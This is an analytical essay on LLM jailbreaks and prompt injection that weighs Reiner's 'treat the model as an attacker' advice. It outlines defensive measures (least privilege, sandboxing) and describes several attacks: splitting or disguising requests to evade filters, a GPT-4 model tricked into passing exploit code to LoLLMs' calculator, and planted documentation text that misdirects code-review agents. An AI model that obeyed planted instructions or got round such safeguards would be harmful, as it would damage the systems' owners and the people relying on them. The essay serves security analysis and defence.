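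Later testing found two general weaknesses. Attackers could scatter pieces of a request through harmless text, or have the model disguise its answer so that a filter checking only the answer would not flag it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, responded with a filter that checks the reply together with the prompt. To reduce computation, they added a first check that uses the model's internal activity and sends only suspicious exchanges to the larger filter.

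The researchers compared four designs, including their own implementation of the older one. They counted a jailbreak as "high-risk" if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, and as universal if it got the model to answer all eight.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Customer queries refused | Filter cost (older design = 100) |
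|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Filter that reads prompt and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two filters in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Anthropic estimates that the final system adds only about 1% to computing costs, so a company can no longer easily argue that strong filters are too expensive. The gain in security is less certain, because testers made far fewer attempts on the final system than on the older design. They spent about 1,736 hours on it, and its one high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours to find. If the final system were no better than the older one, and discoveries were independent, testers would still have about a 32% chance of finding no universal jailbreak in 198,000 attempts.

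The third row also needs a correction, which Cunningham and colleagues give in a footnote. Participants in the reward programme found no universal jailbreak for that design, but experts outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The zero in the final row could change in the same way.

Some of the successful attacks also made the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks of this type on a multiple-choice science test where guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. The hacking jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 apparently didn't make its answers worse, so defenders can't count on this effect.

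### Can an attacker find a jailbreak before being caught?

There is strong evidence that a jailbreak *exists* for any given system, but none of these studies measured whether an attacker with a certain skill, time and budget will find it before the developer notices.

The tests made some things easier for attackers than they would be in practice. In Anthropic's demonstration, participants learned at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone following dangerous instructions would have to find out by trying them. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged throughout. On a live service, it could investigate users who repeatedly set off the filters and use what it learned to retrain them. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky and retests old jailbreaks to make sure they stay blocked. But the participants were competing for prizes of at most $20,000, and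 a hostile government could spend much more.

A rough calculation shows how much detection could matter. Suppose an attacker needs T hours on average to find a jailbreak, the developer needs D hours on average to catch the attacker, and the chance of each event stays constant over time. The attacker then succeeds first with probability D / (T + D). If D is one hour, an attacker who needs ten minutes succeeds 86% of the time, and one who needs seven hours succeeds 12.5% of the time. Ten independent attackers who each need seven hours still have a 74% chance that at least one succeeds. The one-hour figure is invented, and developers don't publish the real one, although these results depend heavily on it.

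Reiner's limited claim of August 2024 was therefore right about the models of its time, and it has held up well since if it refers to skilled attackers with hours to spend. It applies much less to an amateur asking for help with a biological weapon on a closely monitored service. Ten minutes may still be enough to jailbreak a model on topics that developers defend less heavily.

His unqualified forecast of April 2025 remains unproved. The theorems rest on assumptions that a future system might not satisfy, and the best-defended systems have become harder to attack, as one would expect if defenders were slowly gaining ground. But no system has yet withstood skilled attackers for years. Anthropic has more reason than most to announce such a system, yet when it introduced its final system, it wrote that no AI system on the market had perfectly robust defences.

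## Should a model be treated as an attacker inside the system?

Engineers putting language models into products today can't wait for a perfect guardrail, so Reiner proposes that they stop depending on one. He argued in *AI Treason* that attackers can manipulate the model and do as much damage as its access allows. Engineers should therefore assume breach, in his view, and put the protection around the model.

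This reasoning assumes only that skilled attackers can jailbreak today's models, which the evidence supports. *Anatomy of an LLM RCE* (Reiner, October 2024) explained in more detail where the damage comes from. A language model can only produce text. When it seems to search a database or run a calculation, ordinary software has read its text and acted on it. Reiner assumed that attackers could jailbreak the model, so he thought the real question was whether this connecting software was safe.

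Reiner's example was LoLLMs, a free program that connects users to many different models. Its calculator ran any expression the model passed to it as code. The developers had restricted what that code could do, but Reiner knew a published way around the restrictions. He still had to get one of OpenAI's GPT-4 models to pass his expression to the calculator. The model refused twice, then complied when he disguised the request as routine technical help, which let him run any command on the server. LoLLMs' developers have since fixed the flaw, which didn't require retraining a model.

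### Reiner's rules

Suppose the bookshop gives its model more to do. It can now look up orders, issue refunds and calculate sales figures for the owner. Reiner's main rules would apply as follows:

- Never use the model as a security boundary. If customers must not see each other's orders, telling the model to keep them private isn't enough. The database has to block the request.
- Give the model the least privilege its job requires. It needs the catalogue to recommend novels, but it doesn't need anyone's card number.
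- Make the model act with the end user's permissions. When a customer named Ana logs in, the model looks up orders through Ana's account, so a jailbreak gets Ana only her own orders.
- Check the model's output before using it. The shop's software should reject a refund larger than the original payment, and remove any web code from a reply before a browser displays it.
- Run any code the model writes in a sandbox, an environment isolated from everything else. The sales calculation gets a copy of the figures, but no passwords and no connection to the shop's other computers.

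The third rule protects the shop from a dishonest customer, but much less from planted text. If the owner asks the model to summarise customer reviews, the model has the owner's permissions, which may include changing prices, while it reads text that strangers wrote.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, proposes a stricter version. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. While the bookshop's model reads reviews, it could then do only the few things a reviewer can do. The NCSC's technical director for platforms research, who signs as David C, took the idea from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

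### How an attacker could use the code-review agents

The difference matters in the code-review system from Reiner's *Agents Under Attack*. The company keeps each project's code in a separate repository. A review agent lists the problems in changed code, an analysis agent decides which repository to repair, a developer agent rewrites the code, and a commit agent submits the result as a pull request, a proposal to change the repository.

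Suppose an attacker who can edit only the documentation repository adds a file containing text addressed to the model. When the system reviews the file, this text causes the analysis agent to misidentify the repository that needs repair, choosing one that holds an important product. The developer agent starts work there, and the commit agent has the access needed to save the result. Reiner adds that a second planted instruction could control what the new code does.

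The attacker never had permission to change the product, but the commit agent did. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, because someone with low privileges tricks it into using its high privileges.

Reiner lists four remedies for this attack: least privilege, fewer decisions for the model, guardrails, and testing against known attacks. Either of the first two could stop it without any improvement in the model. The software already has the name of the repository each problem came from, so it can use that name throughout and ignore any other name the analysis agent produces.

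Least privilege is harder to apply here. The commit agent, Reiner says, needs access to every repository to operate, but it needs that access only over the course of a year, not during a single job. For each job, the company could issue a temporary credential that works only in the repository where the problem was found. The attack would then fail even if the planted text fooled all four agents. The agents would also have no more power than the person who wrote the text, as the NCSC post recommends.

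Some of Reiner's other attacks have simple remedies too. Planted text could make the commit agent include a command for the server in the name it gives its work, but the software can reject any name with unexpected characters. Planted text could also make the review agent check the same code endlessly. Limiting the number of passes controls the cost, though the attacker might still use them all up and prevent the system from fixing anything.

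Planted text that tells the review agent to report no problems is much harder to deal with. This attack needs no extra permissions, and "no problems found" is a valid output. If the company relies on the agent to catch insecure code, it has already made the model a security boundary, so it needs a second check, such as a human reviewer or a conventional scanner. A human might also catch the forged change to the product before approving the pull request, although Reiner doesn't discuss this.

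### What the 31% figure measures

Reiner correctly reported that 31% of "targeted code bases" had remote code execution (RCE) flaws, but his description of those flaws as "caused by LLMs" is misleading.

In *LLM4Shell*, the Black Hat Asia talk that Reiner cited, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested 51 apps. They ran their own code through 16 of them (31%) and sent their own commands to a database through one more.

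Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) looked for apps that were likely to be vulnerable rather than taking a random sample, as they explain in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, the full study behind the talk. They found 24 apps by searching the code-sharing site GitHub for six functions they already knew to be dangerous. They found the other 27 in app catalogues and on social networks, using keywords drawn from the descriptions of apps like the first group. The RCE attacks worked on 13 of the 24 apps from GitHub (54%), but on only three of the other 27 (11%).

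So the 31% figure is weak evidence of how common these flaws were among all apps that used language models. The rate may have been much higher among apps that let a model run code. Only 20 of the 51 apps passed a test of whether they could run code. If all 16 vulnerable apps were in that group, as the testing procedure implies, the rate there was 80%. Many of the apps were immature, and 13 of the 51 didn't work properly.

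The phrase "caused by LLMs" is the more serious problem, because Liu and colleagues traced the vulnerabilities to software that ran the model's code without adequate checks. In seven of the 16 apps, they had no defenses to bypass and only had to ask for the code, which the model wrote and the server ran. In another seven, they had to overcome the app's instructions or the model's safeguards, and in the remaining two, restrictions on the code itself.

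This supports Reiner's advice better than his own description does. A model that nobody could jailbreak might still have written the code in the first seven apps, because an app that answers questions by writing code is supposed to write what users ask for. Stronger guardrails might have blocked some of the 16 attacks, but a working sandbox would have contained them all.

### Why put guardrails on a model nobody trusts?

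Reiner tells readers never to trust a language model but still recommends guardrails. This is probably because he also recommends defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection in case one fails.

An example with invented numbers shows why both layers are useful. Suppose a jailbreak could make the bookshop's model issue a fraudulent refund of £50,000, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. The expected loss from one casual attempt is £500. An attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, so the expected loss is about £47,500, counting only one refund. If ordinary software limits each customer to £50 in refunds, that attacker can't take more than £50. The guardrail stops most casual attackers but few persistent ones, so the limit is needed to cap the loss when an attack succeeds.

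Guardrails also give the shop time to notice an attack. David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool use, because attackers will probably need several tries and their failures may reveal them. Someone could have spotted this kind of warning in Reiner's two failed attempts on LoLLMs.

The slogan "LLM == attacker" can't be meant literally, since nobody would let a known attacker issue refunds of any size. David C offers a more practical test, in which engineers imagine giving an attacker direct access to the model's tools and ask what the worst outcome would be. The bookshop could probably tolerate losing £50, but if an organisation can't tolerate the risk that remains after it has added its protections, the job may not be suitable for a language model.

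### What the restrictions cost

One objection to treating the model as an attacker is that restricting the harm it can do often restricts its useful work too. Two of the apps that Liu and colleagues tested ran the model's code in the user's browser instead of on the company's server. This removed the danger to the server, but the browser version of Python supports fewer add-on libraries and can be extremely slow to load the first time. Auto-GPT, an early agent program, ran each piece of code in a separate isolated environment, which the researchers say made it significantly less efficient. They thought many developers were unwilling to accept such drawbacks, and that others weren't thinking about security.

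Isolation isn't perfect either. Other researchers had already escaped Auto-GPT's environment by overwriting a configuration file. But engineers can usually find and fix a flaw like that, which is harder to do with whatever makes a model vulnerable to jailbreaks.

Limiting an agent's privileges reduces its usefulness most when its whole purpose is to act on what strangers write. An assistant that reads a customer's email and then has only that customer's privileges can't move a meeting in its owner's calendar, even if the customer has a good reason to ask. The owner could approve each action, but then the assistant saves less time. Agents in some other jobs would keep most of their usefulness. The code-review agents, for example, could still repair every repository, one job at a time, with temporary credentials.

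David C accepts that security will require restrictions. The NCSC post advises developers to concentrate on safeguards outside the model that apply fixed rules, not only on keeping malicious text away from it. Marking outside text as data can make an attack harder, but blocking known phrases is weak because attackers can reword them endlessly. David C also warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. For design ideas, the post points to work by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, whose 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* introduced a system called CaMeL. Developers have to measure how much usefulness a design sacrifices on their own tasks.

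### When the text is itself the harm

Reiner's rules protect only the system around the model, so they don't protect other people from what an attacker does with the model's answer. In *AI Treason* he called harmful answers "not too bad", partly because the information was already on the internet.

That is reasonable for a bookshop's chatbot, where a bad answer does little harm, but much less so for a model that can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Such a model can be dangerous without access to anyone's database, because the attacker can carry out its instructions or connect it to their own tools. The internet is also a poor comparison if the model can adapt its advice to the attacker's situation and explain why an attempt failed.

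Unit 42's *Next Exploit Opportunities* (21 October 2026) describes a criminal who got past a model's safety controls and used AI to help plan and carry out crimes, including stealing login details, planning fraud over internet telephone services and copying data out of databases. Least privilege on the victims' systems might have limited the damage, but restricting what a company's own model can reach doesn't restrict a model that the criminal is directing. The result seems more serious than a screenshot of a jailbroken model's output, though one case isn't enough to establish how much the AI added to what this person could have done without it.

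Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers' safeguards and testing determine whether people can use a system for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Eadicicco (2026) reported for CNN on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. According to WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026), the pause will last until the company has better internal systems for flagging harm.

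Delaying a product is expensive, so the pause is better evidence of what Anthropic believes than a statement alone. The pause doesn't show how much harm jailbroken models have done, and Anthropic also benefits from a reputation for caution. Still, Anthropic evidently thinks filters matter enough to delay a release, which is hard to reconcile with "not too bad".

In another way, the pause fits Reiner's thinking quite well. A developer that doesn't trust its filters can limit who uses the model, much as an engineer limits what a model can reach. But once the developer releases the model to the public, its guardrails and its monitoring of users are most of what keeps dangerous answers from the people asking for them, because it can't restrict what a person does with an answer the way a sandbox restricts a model.

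### Does Claim C hold?

Engineers already rely on imperfect barriers, so Claim C, that a model must never serve as a security boundary, still needs a reason to think models are worse than those.

David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into an ordinary field on a website. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because its instructions and the text it reads form one sequence of tokens, from which it predicts the next. Developers can train a model to give some parts of the sequence priority, but David C thinks there's a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

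This is a strong reason to distrust current models that read outside text, and it comes from a government agency that doesn't sell identity security software. But someone may invent a model that keeps instructions and data apart, and the argument wouldn't apply to it. The argument is also weaker for ordinary jailbreaks, where the user gives the harmful instruction openly and the model only has to recognise it.

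Reiner's advice is sound for agents with access to tools, even if his forecast that attackers will always succeed proves wrong, because software that runs a stranger's code unchecked is dangerous however well the model behaves. "Never" goes too far for harmful text, where a developer that releases a model has to rely partly on its guardrails. A more defensible rule is that nobody should leave a language model as the only barrier to harm that ordinary software could prevent.
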